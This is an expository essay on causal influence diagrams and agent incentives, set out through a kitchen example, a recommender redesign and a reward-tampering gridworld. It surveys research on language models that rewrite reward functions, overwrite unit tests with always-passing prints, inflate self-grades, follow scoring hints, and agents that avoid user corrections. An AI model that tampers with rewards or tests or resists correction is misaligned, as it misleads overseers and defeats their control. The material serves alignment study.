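A path is open if information gets through every node on it. Two variables are d-separated if no path between them is open.

The fitness tracker illustrates the second rule, which is less intuitive. The tracker's firmware and the person's activity both influence the step count. Knowing only how the firmware works doesn't help the program infer how active the person is. But once the program has seen a high step count, it helps a lot to know that the firmware counts every wave of the arm as a step.

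A variable *X* has *value of information* if the agent could do better by seeing it before making its decision *D*. Writing 𝒱* for the highest expected utility that any policy can reach, this means

$$\mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}_{X\to D})>\mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}_{X\not\to D}),$$

where the model on the left has an information link from *X* to *D* and the one on the right doesn't. *X* can't be a consequence of *D*, because the agent would then have to see a result before causing it.

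The graphical test asks whether *X* could still tell the agent something about its utility, given its decision and everything else it sees:

$$X\not\perp \mathbf{U}^D \mid (\mathbf{Pa}^D\cup\{D\})\setminus\{X\}.$$

Here **Pa**ᴰ is the set of variables the agent sees, **U**ᴰ is the set of utility nodes its decision can affect, and the crossed-out symbol means "not d-separated". If *X* meets this condition, the graph *admits* value of information for *X*, meaning that *X* has value of information in at least one model with this graph.

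Activity passes because it directly influences fitness, and the step count passes because activity is a common cause of the step count and fitness. If the tracker also estimated walking distance from the step count alone, that estimate would fail, because its only path to fitness goes back through the step count, which the program already knows. Other researchers had already proved that an optimal agent can ignore any observation that fails, which is called *nonrequisite*. Everitt and colleagues proved the converse for a single decision. They showed that whenever a variable passes, some choice of numbers makes it useful, so no test that uses only the graph could rule out more variables.

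### Response incentives

A policy *responds* to *X* if setting *X* to some value from outside would change the decision in at least one case. In symbols, there is a value *x* and a setting ε of the random inputs for which

$$D_x(\varepsilon)\neq D(\varepsilon).$$

*X* has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy responds to interventions on *X*. Everitt, Fox and colleagues point out in *Incentives from a causal perspective* that these interventions are post-policy, so the agent cannot adapt its policy to them.

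A diagram's *minimal reduction* is the graph left after deleting the information link from every nonrequisite observation. The diagram admits a response incentive on *X* exactly when the minimal reduction contains a directed path from *X* to the decision, meaning a path that follows the arrows. Deleting the links is justified because there is always an optimal policy that ignores the nonrequisite observations, so changes that reach the agent only through them don't affect that policy.

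An agent can respond to something it never sees. In another of Everitt and colleagues' examples, a university program predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race influences which school people attend, and the school influences their education and so their grades. Gender influences none of these, so the minimal reduction removes the link from gender to the prediction. The path from race through the school to the prediction remains, so the graph admits a response incentive on race. Race has no value of information here, because it adds nothing once the program knows the school. If the designers hide the school, the program can no longer respond to race, but it could now gain by learning an applicant's race.

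### Value of control and instrumental control incentives

*X* has *value of control* if the agent could do better by choosing how *X* behaves, as well as making its own decision:

$$\mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M})<\max_{g^X}\,\mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}_{g^X}).$$

The left side is the best the agent can do in the original model. On the right, the agent first picks a new function *g*ˣ for *X*, which can use only *X*'s existing inputs, and then the best policy to go with it. A graph admits value of control when its minimal reduction has a directed path from *X* to a utility node. The calorie program would benefit if the person were more active, since activity improves fitness directly. It would also benefit from better firmware, but only because the step count would then be more informative. Everitt and colleagues (2019) call these direct control and control for information, respectively.

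A variable can have value of control even if the agent cannot influence it. Someone deciding whether to water a lawn would like to control the weather, but the sprinkler doesn't affect it. An *instrumental control incentive* exists only if the agent can influence the variable and doing so affects its utility. Everitt and colleagues explain this by imagining two copies of the agent's decision. One copy affects the world only through *X*, and the other affects it in every other way. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on *X* if the first copy affects its utility.

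The formal definition uses a *nested counterfactual*, which is one counterfactual inside another. Suppose a program shows someone political posts. Let *O* be the person's resulting opinion, *U* the number of clicks, and *d* apolitical posts. Then *O*_d is the opinion the person would have had after seeing the apolitical posts instead. *U* with the subscript *O*_d is the number of clicks the same political posts would have received if the person had held that opinion.

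In general, there is an instrumental control incentive on *X*, in a situation where the agent has observed **pa**ᴰ, if putting an alternative decision *d* into this expression changes the expected utility under every optimal policy π*:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\,\mathcal{U}_{X_d}-\mathcal{U}\;\big|\;\mathbf{pa}^D\,\big]\neq 0.$$

The causal inference literature calls the left side a *natural indirect effect*, the part of the decision's effect on utility that passes through *X*, with everything else left as it would naturally have been. A graph admits the incentive exactly when it has a directed path from the decision through *X* to a utility node. If the decision changes *X* but no directed path leads from *X* to a utility node, the change is a side effect and doesn't count as an incentive.

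Everitt, Carey and colleagues, in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, apply all four concepts to an agent that sees a starting state, acts, and receives a reward that depends on the next state. The starting state has value of information, a response incentive and value of control, but no instrumental control incentive, because the agent can't influence it. The next state has value of control and an instrumental control incentive, but it comes too late for the agent to see or respond to. They note that older papers call value of information an "observation incentive" and value of control an "intervention incentive".

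### The kitchen drawn twice

Everitt and colleagues' criteria apply directly to the two cooks, although their work includes no similar example. The diagrams differ only in where one arrow starts. The dotted arrow is the information link.

The *preference diagram*, for the preference-directed cook:

```
    ┌────────────────────────────────────┐
    │                                    ▼
preference ───→ reading ··→ dish ───→ utility
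```

The *reading diagram*, for the measurement-directed cook:

```
                   ┌─────────────────────┐
                   │                     ▼
preference ───→ reading ··→ dish ───→ utility
```

| Incentive | Preference diagram | Reading diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Response incentive on the preference | possible | possible |
| Value of information for the preference | possible | ruled out |
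| Value of control over the reading | possible | possible |
| Instrumental control incentive on the preference or the reading | ruled out | ruled out |

The reading is a requisite observation for both cooks, so the minimal reduction removes nothing from either diagram. In both diagrams, a path runs from the diner's preference through the reading to the dish, and both cooks have a reason to base the dish on the reading. A cook whose dish changes when the diner's preference changes could therefore be either one.

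Value of information does distinguish the two cooks. In the preference diagram, an arrow goes straight from the preference to the utility. In the reading diagram, every path from the preference to the utility passes through the reading or the dish, both of which the cook already knows, so only the preference-directed cook would benefit from learning the diner's preference once the form has arrived. Before then, there is no information link from the reading, so the path from preference through reading to utility is open and the measurement-directed cook could benefit too.

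The reading can have value of control for both cooks, but for different reasons. The preference-directed cook would like a more accurate form, because the reading affects its utility through its choice of dish. For the measurement-directed cook, the reading is part of the target. But in the kitchen as described, this cook already matches the form every night, so it would gain nothing from controlling the reading.

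Everitt and colleagues (2019) used value of information in a similar way. They compared two hypothetical universities that see only which department each applicant chose. One uses this to fit the right number of students into each department, while the other uses it to covertly change the balance of men and women. At both, gender affects admission through the choice of department, but only the second university could benefit from knowing an applicant's gender.

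The criteria also explain why telling the cook that the form was broken worked. A fault in the form can be drawn as a node with arrows to the reading and to an announcement that the cook hears. In the preference diagram, a path runs from the announcement back to the fault, on to the reading, back to the preference and then to the utility. This path is open because two arrows meet at the reading, which the cook has seen. In the reading diagram, the path from the fault to the utility runs through the reading, and seeing the reading closes it. The announcement is then nonrequisite, so the minimal reduction removes its link, and there is no response incentive on the announcement.

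This suggests a test in which nobody needs to know what the diner wants. The experimenter can offer to tell the cook whether the form is working tonight. Suppose the form jams on "beans" on half of all nights, at random. A preference-directed cook that can't tell whether the form is jammed does best to serve fish every night, and succeeds with probability 0.7. If it could tell, it would serve fish when the form was jammed and follow the form otherwise, succeeding with probability 0.8. The information is worth 0.10 to this cook, but nothing to a cook that wants to match the form whether or not it is jammed.

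### A rating after the meal

So far the cooks could not affect the measurement. Now suppose the diner also rates each dinner "good" or "bad" afterwards, and the rating is correct 90% of the time. The preference and the dish both influence the rating. The preference-directed cook's utility still depends on the preference and the dish, and no arrow leads from the rating to that utility. The measurement-directed cook now aims for a "good" rating, so its utility depends on the rating alone.

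Only the measurement-directed cook can have an instrumental control incentive on the rating, because only its diagram has a path from the dish through the rating to the utility. The nested counterfactual gives the size of the effect. After a reading of "fish", this cook serves fish and gets a good rating with probability 0.86. If it still served fish but the rating were what beans would have received, the probability of a good rating would be 0.14. The same substitution leaves the preference-directed cook's chance of success at 0.95, because its success doesn't depend on the rating.

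The information test, however, no longer works. Knowing what the diner wants helps a cook win a good rating, so the graph has an open path from the preference through the rating to the utility. The measurement-directed cook gets a good rating with probability 0.82 by following the form, and would get one with probability 0.90 if it knew the diner's wish. A look is therefore worth 0.08 to this cook and 0.10 to the preference-directed one, and an experimenter would learn very little from seeing both give something up for a look.

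A kitchen could test for the control incentive by having the cook act out both copies of the decision, preparing one plate for the diner and another for an inspector. The inspector knows what the diner wants and fills in the rating based only on the inspector's plate. The cook will put effort into the diner's plate if it is preference-directed, or into the inspector's if it is measurement-directed.

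A cook that cares only about the diner will also get high ratings, so high ratings would not be evidence of a control incentive. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, an extended version of the 2021 paper in Carey's thesis, adds the *impact incentive* to describe such effects. A variable has an impact incentive if every optimal policy moves it some distance from where a chosen baseline policy would leave it, whether or not the agent benefits from the change. A graph admits an impact incentive when the variable and a utility node are both downstream of the decision. If the baseline is a cook that picks dishes at random, both cooks have an impact incentive on the rating. The extended version also proves that intention, in the sense used by Ward and colleagues, has the same graphical criterion as the instrumental control incentive. The preference-directed cook therefore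 raises its ratings without intending to.

The arrow from the dish to the rating stands for any way the cook's choice affects the rating. The diagram looks the same whether or not the cook can forge the slip.

### The recommender and its redesign

Everitt and colleagues' main safety example is a program that chooses which posts to show a user and is rewarded for clicks. The program is given a model of the user's original opinions. The posts may change those opinions, and the clicks depend on both the posts and the changed opinions. Because a path runs from the posts through the user's opinions to the clicks, the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on the opinions. For instance, an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, in which case posts that stir up strong emotions would earn the program more clicks.

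Their redesign changes only the reward, which is now based on the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original preferences. The diagram has no path from the changed opinions to the predicted clicks, so the program can't increase its reward by changing the user's opinions. It still has an instrumental control incentive on the predicted clicks, so it still looks for posts the user would like. The redesign works only if the model predicts what the user would click on with their original preferences. If the training data came from people whose opinions had already shifted in response to earlier posts, the reward would include the effect of that shift. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict the clicks each post would get if it were offered on its own.

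Under the redesign, the user's opinions have no value of information once the program sees the model of them, because every path from the opinions to the reward passes through the model. The reading diagram has the same structure. The redesign removes the program's reason to manipulate the user, but the program now aims at a measurement of what the user likes, and it will follow the model even where the model is wrong. Under the original reward, the user's real opinions did have value of information, because they affected the real clicks.

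The version in Carey's thesis rewards the program for the clicks the user would have made after seeing posts that did not change their opinions. Nobody can observe those clicks, because the user saw the real posts instead. Carey cites work by Carroll and colleagues that infers them from gradual shifts in users' behaviour, under additional assumptions. Even then, opinions may drift as a side effect, since the most persuasive posts could be the ones the user wanted to see anyway. A penalty for moving opinions away from a baseline would limit the drift, but it would also make the reward depend on the user's opinions again, which would give the program an incentive to control them to keep them near the baseline.

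### What the graph leaves open

A graph can rule out an incentive, but it can't show that one is more than possible. Suppose the questionnaire is right 60% of the time instead of 90%. The preference-directed cook then does best to ignore it and serve fish every night, so it no longer responds to the diner's wish, while the measurement-directed cook still follows the questionnaire. You could now tell the cooks apart from an ordinary log of dinners, but both diagrams are unchanged and still allow a response incentive on the preference. Carey notes that nobody has yet established how often an incentive is present when the graph allows it. Graphs also don't measure an incentive's strength, so they can't show that seeing the diner's wish is worth 0.10 to one cook and 0.08 to the other.

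The causal structure also has to be right. Everitt and colleagues give pairs of diagrams that predict the same data for every policy the agent could follow, yet differ in their incentives. For the two cooks, the most important arrow is the one into the utility node, and the experimenter doesn't know where it starts. A diagram can only show what each possible starting point would imply, so the experimenter still has to run the test to find out which is correct.

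Developers are better placed than outsiders to apply these criteria because they know the objective they trained a system on. But the criteria describe optimal policies, and a trained system may not be optimal for its training objective or any other. The habitual cook would look like an optimal agent in the reading diagram until someone swapped the words on its copy of the form. Researchers also can't fully explain when a system uses one variable as a proxy for another. Everitt and colleagues say that value of information and response incentives give clues but not a complete answer.

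The result can also depend on what counts as the agent. Carey illustrates this with a Q-learner, a program that estimates the expected reward from each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. If the whole program is the agent and the reward is its utility, the next state of the world lies on the causal path from its action to its utility, so the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on that state. If the agent is only the part that picks the highest estimate, and that estimate is its utility, the next state is a side effect. The program behaves identically under both descriptions, and any harm it does to the next state is equally tailored to its objective.

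### Several decisions

The criteria in the 2021 paper apply to an agent that makes one decision. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to extend them to longer interactions. An analyst can hold every decision but one fixed, although an agent might change its later decisions if it learned more or gained more control. The analyst can also treat the agent's whole policy as a single decision, but this works only when there is one agent, and it doesn't show which decision an incentive belongs to. When there are other agents, extra information can leave an agent worse off, for example if an adversary knows that the agent has it and becomes more cautious.

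Carey's extended version uses a combination lock to show that an incentive at one decision can depend on the choice made at another. The lock has two dials and opens only at 9 and 9. An agent that sets the first dial to 9 has an instrumental control incentive on the second, but an agent that sets it to 8 does not, because the lock will stay shut whatever it does next. One can therefore ask whether an incentive exists under all optimal choices at the other decisions, under at least one optimal choice, under all choices, or under at least one choice. The single-decision criteria can still rule incentives out. If a criterion excludes an incentive when one treats the other decisions as chance nodes, that incentive is absent in all four senses.

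Value of information also has a complete criterion when an agent makes several decisions, as long as the agent never forgets anything it would still need. Carey's thesis extends part of this result to agents that do forget.

Several dinners in a row complicate the rating test. If the diner's tastes carry over from one night to the next, tonight's rating helps a preference-directed cook choose tomorrow's dish. The graph then has a path from tonight's dish through the rating and tomorrow's dish to tomorrow's satisfaction, so it admits an instrumental control incentive on the rating for this cook too. Because the cook wants the information the rating provides, it might serve beans one evening just to see how the diner reacts, even though it expects a worse rating. An experimenter can remove this path by keeping the ratings sealed until the last dinner is over. The preference-directed cook then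 has no use for them, while a cook that wants good ratings still cares about them as much as before.

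## When does an agent gain by tampering with the measurement?

In the kitchen diagram, a single arrow from the cook's choice to the rating covers both cooking well and forging the rating slips. In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues split that arrow into its parts. *Tampering* means influencing the measurement process so that its readings stop tracking what its designers intended. The more detailed diagram shows where an agent could tamper and why it might benefit.

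### The reward function and its inputs

A *reward function* is a rule, usually a computer program, that takes in information about the world and returns the observed reward. An agent can tamper with the function by changing its code or interfering with the feedback that trains it. It can also feed the function false information. Suppose a restaurant uses a program to calculate cooks' bonuses from customers' rating slips. A cook could tamper with the function by editing the program, or with its inputs by forging slips.

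Everitt and colleagues give examples of both kinds of tampering. A bug in some versions of Super Mario lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score. In a 1954 experiment, rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre kept pressing the button that activated it, even forgetting to eat and sleep. The term "wireheading" comes from experiments like this one. For input tampering, Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving.

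In the formal model, the agent takes an action *A*ₜ at each step *t*, which helps determine the next state of the world. The observed and intended rewards at step *t* are

$$R_t=R(S_t;\Theta^R_t)\qquad\text{and}\qquad R^*_t=R(S_t;\Theta^R_*).$$

The reward the agent receives and the reward the user intends both depend on the state *S*ₜ, but they use different settings of the reward function. Θᴿₜ is the settings in force at that step, and Θᴿ with a star is the settings the user intends. The settings in force can change over time because the user corrects them or the agent alters them. To model input tampering, Everitt and colleagues give the reward function only an observation of the state as input. Another variable, Θᴼₜ, describes how the features that matter for the task appear in that observation.

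An action can then raise the reward by three routes:

```
doing the task:       action → state → reward
function tampering:   action → function's settings → reward
input tampering:      action → how the state shows up → observation → reward
```

The user cares about the state and rarely about anything else on these paths, so the designers want the agent to use the first path. But all three paths run from a decision to the agent's utility, so the diagram also allows an instrumental control incentive on the settings and the observation. The agent would gain nothing by changing the reward function, though, if it already gave every state the maximum reward.

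### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues work this out in a small grid where an agent pushes objects around by walking into them. The grid contains one diamond, two rocks and a goal area. The user wants the diamond in the goal area and the rocks kept out. At every step the agent receives

$$R_t=\theta_{\text{diamond}}\times(\text{diamonds in goal area})+\theta_{\text{rock}}\times(\text{rocks in goal area}),$$

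where each parameter is either +1 or −1. The user intends +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but the function starts with these the wrong way round. Walking over the tile where the user stands sets both parameters to their intended values. Two other tiles each flip one parameter whenever the agent steps on them.

The agent has three main options. The rewards below are for each step after it has finished moving objects:

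| What the agent does | Diamond, rock parameters | In the goal area | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits the user and fetches the diamond | +1, −1 | 1 diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Walks around the user and fetches the rocks | −1, +1 | 2 rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Sets both parameters to +1 and fetches everything | +1, +1 | 1 diamond, 2 rocks | 3 | −1 |

A standard agent, which maximises total observed reward, takes the third option. It earns 3 per step, although the user would have been better off with an empty goal area. The agent needs only one flip. It can flip the diamond parameter at the start, or visit the user first and then flip the rock parameter, so accepting a correction doesn't show that it will leave the function alone afterwards.

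The second option also counts as tampering because the agent avoids a correction the user was relying on, even though it never changes a parameter. This option is worse for the user than the third, which at least delivers the diamond.

Tampering takes time, so an agent doesn't always gain by it. Suppose the first option would leave *n* steps to spare and the third takes *d* steps longer. The agent is certain to gain more from the third option if 3(*n* − *d*) > *n*, that is, if *n* > 1.5*d*. If the extra work takes 20 steps, more than 30 spare steps are enough. In a short episode, the same agent might fetch the diamond and look honest.

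A second version of the grid involves input tampering. The agent sees only four tiles at a time, and the reward function counts the diamonds in the latest view of the goal area. One special tile adds a fake diamond to the view each time the agent steps on it, until a fifth step removes all the fakes. Each fake works like a picture taped to the camera lens, and it moves with the agent. The agent earns the most by covering all four tiles with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area. The function could then count four diamonds even though the real one has not moved and the intended reward is 0.

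Those pictures also block the agent's own view, which gives it a reason not to use them if it still needs to see where it is going. Everitt and colleagues point out that this reason disappears when the agent and the reward function have separate sensors, which makes the incentive to tamper stronger.

### Who says what the measurement is

The agent's moves alone can't show that it has tampered. Stepping on the user's tile and stepping on a parameter tile both change the reward function, and only the designers' intentions make one a correction and the other tampering. Everitt and colleagues therefore require a list of conditions under which the user expects the reward function to end up right. Here the conditions are that the agent doesn't walk around the user and doesn't visit the parameter tiles. An agent tampers with the reward function if it influences the function by breaking one of these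 conditions. Without the labels, the standard agent has solved a puzzle in which stepping on a tile and moving three objects earns 3 points per step.

A similar problem arises with the reward function's inputs. An agent can change them acceptably by turning its head, but it can also change them by taping a picture to the camera lens. The camera then still shows what is in front of it, which is the picture, so we can't define tampering as making the camera stop doing that. The definition has to refer to the features that matter for the task, such as where the diamonds are, and to how much their appearance may vary, and someone has to specify both.

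People can agree on what a system did and still disagree on whether it tampered with the reward itself. In one case, a model that had to minimise the time taken to compute a function overwrote the timer to return zero. In the discussion under *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, one participant thought this looked like an attack on the reward itself. Another preferred to treat the timer as an input, like a camera, but accepted that there would be borderline cases.

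Tampering also differs from most *specification gaming*, in which an agent finds unintended ways to score well. If the reward function gives too much reward to some state, an agent can go to that state without altering the function or its inputs. Everitt and colleagues treat input tampering as the kind of specification gaming in which the agent scores well because the function receives false information.

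An experimenter who wants to count tampering first has to decide what qualifies. A coding agent that edits a test file might be cheating or repairing a test that was wrong. Whether the edit counts as tampering depends on whether the user had put the tests off limits.

### Experiments with language models

Early evidence suggested that language models would tamper with their rewards, but very rarely. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that became progressively easier to game. Some models then rewrote their own reward function, which they had not practised in training. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, puts the rate at 8 in 33,000 trials. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), Uuk, Koivula and colleagues note that neither retraining the models on honest behaviour nor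 training them to be harmless eliminated the tampering. They also note that the sequence of tasks was artificial, so the result doesn't show how often models would tamper under ordinary conditions.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested models without any such preparation. They turned a set of classic gridworlds into text and gave four models the grid and the available actions, but no description of the goal or the reward. In one grid the agent should water tomatoes, but it can also use a bucket that makes every tomato look watered. The observed reward counts the tomatoes that look watered, and a hidden reward counts those that are:

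| Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |

The first three models benefited from false observations. But none of them exploited the bucket fully, since the highest possible observed reward is about 55. A model that doesn't know its task could also step on the bucket by accident while exploring. In another grid, Çağatan and Zhao found that an accident made a model look safe. Qwen3-235B-Thinking mistook the shutdown tile for an item to collect, so it didn't resist shutdown and got a high safety score.

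They then trained smaller models by reinforcement learning, though not on the tomato task. In a boat race that rewards crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. Their observed reward reached about 22, while their hidden reward, which measures progress around the course, ended near zero. This is specification gaming rather than tampering, because the arrows and the reward worked as designed throughout.

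Tampering becomes much more common when training rewards the tampering itself. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, first prove a simple result about when it pays. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1. A tampering action *w* is always available and always earns 1, while an honest action earns at most *r*, which is less than 1. The agent values a reward one step later at γ times its present value, where γ is below 1. Tampering forever is then worth 1/(1 − γ). Acting honestly once and doing the best possible thing afterwards is worth at most *r* + γ/(1 − γ). Writing *Q* for these values, the difference is

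$$Q(w)-Q(\text{honest})\;\ge\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\Big(r+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big)=1-r>0.$$

The guaranteed gain, 1 − *r*, is larger when honest work earns less reward. The proof assumes that tampering is instant and carries no penalty, so it doesn't cover the rocks-and-diamonds grid, where the agent has to walk to the right tile.

To test this, Africa and Ting had two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters do a task under three conditions. In the first, the models graded their own answers, and the grade was the reward. In the second, they still graded themselves, but the reward came from an outside check. In the third, they didn't grade themselves. The first two conditions used the same prompts, so they differed only in whether the grade affected the reward.

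The effect was largest for writing one-sentence summaries. When Llama-3.1-8B's grade for its own summaries was its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95, while the quality of the summaries, measured by overlap with reference summaries, stayed around 0.05. With outside rewards and no self-grading, quality was about 0.20. The model overrated itself by 0.92 when its grades determined its reward and by about 0.55 when they had no effect, so tying reward to the grades explains only part of the inflation.

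This experiment made tampering very easy to learn. In the first condition, the summaries had no effect on the reward, so training did not reinforce good ones. The other model, Mistral-7B, still got 75% of arithmetic problems right while inflating its grades.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, gave models a choice between doing the task and tampering with the tests. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems from LeetCode. A program earned 0.5 points for compiling and 3 more for passing every test. The models could also earn those 3 points by overwriting the function that ran the tests, though nobody told them to.

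In all five runs of each model, training went through the same three stages. During roughly the first ten steps, the models often rewrote the tests, but their own programs failed the new ones. They then went back to trying to solve the problems, with little success. After about 25 steps, they started overwriting the tests again, with print statements that always passed.

The model may have made those first rewrites out of a habit of writing a few tests alongside its solution, without trying to cheat. That habit would produce much the same code, and training could then have favoured whichever versions happened to pass.

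By the end of training, Phi-4-mini rewrote the tests 99.9% of the time when it had access to them, and Llama-3.2-3B did so 78.9% of the time. Copies trained without access did so 2.5% and 1.9% of the time when later given access. Training with access also left the models much less able to do the task. Without access to the tests, the Phi-4-mini that had learned to rewrite them solved 1.2% of the problems, compared with 15.2% for the copy that hadn't.

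The models gained by tampering because they solved few of the problems. A model that solves 15.2% of them earns an average of about 0.46 test points per honest attempt, while a successful rewrite of the tests earns 3. When Wu and Tang switched to easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never returned to rewriting tests. Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer, did return to it. Limiting how many correct solutions could count towards each training update made both models return to tampering sooner. A model that solved every problem would have gained nothing by tampering, so an agent's good behaviour on tasks it finds easy tells us little about what it would do on harder ones.

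Other models have been slower to learn such exploits. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. The team found it harder than expected to teach models these exploits through reinforcement learning, and suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to apply an exploit learned on one problem to others. Yet Wu and Tang's Qwen 3 models rewrote tests more than 75% of the time. This may be because Wu and Tang's loophole was the same on every problem, so the models had to learn only one exploit.

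Wu and Tang deliberately gave the models access to the tests, and say that developers would normally withhold it. But the wider problem extends beyond small models. According to *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), developers' own reports show recent frontier models scoring well in ways the developers didn't intend, in some cases causing real-world incidents.

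### Learned exploit or desire for reward?

Whether a trained system wants reward is an empirical question, and these results don't settle it. Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily produce a system that wants reward. In training, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Rewarding a robot for picking up trash may strengthen its tendency to recognise and collect trash without making it care about the number it receives.

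In a later post, Turner applies this to recent language models. People use "reward hacking" to mean both pursuing reward for its own sake and finding unintended solutions, such as hard-coding the answers to unit tests. Turner thinks nearly everything observed so far is the second kind, and cites as support Denison and colleagues' experiment, in which Claude almost never tampered with a plainly broken reward function.

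That rate is weaker evidence now that Wu and Tang's models have rewritten their tests almost every time. But their result doesn't show that the models wanted reward either, since a model can tamper purely out of habit. Everitt and colleagues classify behaviour by which part of the world the agent changes, while Turner asks why the agent changes it.

Turner also proposes a test for a "reward optimizer", a system that reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. To be a counterexample to Turner's prediction, a system would have to do this more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, after standard reinforcement learning and without instructions to maximise reward. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal.

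Phi-4-mini comes close to being a clear case of an agent acting on the measurement, because it learned to alter the code that computed its reward without being told to. But Wu and Tang gave it only one kind of task and one loophole, and it never had to choose between a working program that earned nothing and a broken one that earned full marks. An experimenter could learn more by changing the loophole after training, so that print statements no longer pass the tests but editing a score file does. A model with a fixed habit would keep writing print statements, while one pursuing the score would look for the new loophole.

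Turner has withdrawn one part of the original 2022 argument, the claim that a system wouldn't know about reward early in training and so would have no chance to develop a desire for it. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, and may even have absorbed the idea that clever AIs pursue it. Turner now considers reward optimizers more likely, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce one spontaneously.

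The claim is about *policy-gradient* methods, which adjust a model towards outputs that scored well. It doesn't apply to Everitt and colleagues' standard agent, which maximises observed reward by definition. Critics think there are more exceptions. *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer gwern as arguing that reward is the target for a wide range of reinforcement learning algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments that would settle which ones.

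A commenter on Turner's post suggests a middle position. Models such as OpenAI's o3 seem to want to "solve the task", and will sometimes do strange things that training never rewarded to do so. Their idea of solving it is closer to what earns reward than to what people intended, and can include interfering with tests. The commenter doubts that o3 would seize control of its reward if it could, but expects that a stronger version of this tendency would be dangerous for similar reasons. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* separates such motives from rote exploits, such as hard-coding an answer, because the two pose different threats.

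Another participant asks why the distinction matters, since a model will rarely have the chance to overwrite its reward directly. One reply is that if developers knew a model was pursuing the reward itself, they would have much more reason to protect the reward function from interference.

The strongest evidence that these are not only learned exploits comes from o3's training. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes tests on versions of the model saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The model was told to give one kind of answer, while a hint about the scoring favoured an odd number. As training went on, the model increasingly followed the hint. The late version did so even when it had to decode the hint from Brainfuck, a notoriously hard-to-read programming language. It still sometimes followed the hint after being told that doing so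 would be misaligned, or that humans would review its reasoning if it did.

This is hard to explain as one rote trick, because the model had to work out what the scoring rewarded. Some of its reasoning suggests that it may still have treated the hint as a clue to what the developers really wanted. OpenAI researchers also warn that models can distrust claims in a prompt, which makes such tests unreliable measures of reward-seeking. The final version of o3 followed the hint less often, but it isn't clear how much safety training removed the tendency and how much it only hid it.

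The results don't show whether the model wanted reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. One commenter on *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* argues that only a model focused on immediate reward would cheat so openly, since one with long-term plans would try to avoid detection. The post's author replies that training had not yet penalised the model for seeming misaligned, so a model with long-term plans would have had little reason to hide.

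## Which objectives remove the incentive to tamper?

Everitt and colleagues look for objectives that give an agent nothing to gain from tampering with its reward process. They doubt that isolating or encrypting that process would stop a sufficiently capable agent. In the diagram, such an objective removes the paths through the reward function's settings and inputs while keeping the path through the task. They work out what each design would do in the rocks-and-diamonds grid, where the reward function initially favours rocks although the user wants diamonds.

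### Judging the future by today's reward function

A standard agent can gain by changing its reward function because the function in force at each later step will calculate its later rewards. Under *current-reward-function optimisation*, an idea that Everitt and colleagues trace to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, the agent at step *k* predicts the future states and scores all of them with the function in force at step *k*. If *m* is the last step, the two objectives are

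$$\text{standard: }\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(S_t;\Theta^R_t)\qquad\qquad\text{current function: }\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(S_t;\Theta^R_k).$$

Suppose a cook with the second objective considers rewriting the program that calculates its bonus. The cook predicts the dinners that would follow and scores them with the program as it is now. The rewrite wouldn't improve the dinners, so the cook gains nothing by it.

This removes the direct path from the later settings to the reward, but an indirect one remains. The agent scores future results with today's reward function, but tomorrow it will act on tomorrow's. Changing tomorrow's function therefore affects those results by changing what the agent does. For example, an agent might push rocks into the goal area, accept a correction and then push them out again. Everitt and colleagues call this *time-inconsistency* and describe two versions of the agent, one that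 plans for it and one that doesn't.

The version that anticipates later changes of objective tries to ensure that its future self keeps pursuing the current one. It therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the later settings and acts to keep them as they are. In the grid, it avoids the user, leaves the parameter tiles alone and gathers rocks. Such an agent would protect a correct reward function from accidental changes, but it also keeps the user from fixing a wrong one.

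The other version plans as if it will go on choosing every action by today's function. In its plans, later changes to the function don't affect its actions, so it has no reason to prevent a correction or to cause one. It sets off for the rocks by the direct route, which crosses the user's tile. The user corrects the function, and the agent gathers diamonds from then on. If the user were in a far corner instead, the agent would walk straight to the rocks without being corrected.

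Whether an agent ignores or anticipates later changes may depend on its learning algorithm. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning naturally ignores them, while some variants of SARSA, a similar algorithm that learns from the actions it actually goes on to take, naturally anticipate them.

These results rest on three assumptions, each of which can fail:

- The reward function is *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people or agents can read it, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate.
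- The reward function is *uninformative* about how the world will behave. If the user's reaction to a change would reveal something useful, an agent might make the change just to see the reaction. The version that ignores later changes doesn't need this assumption, because it plans as if it will never see the later settings.
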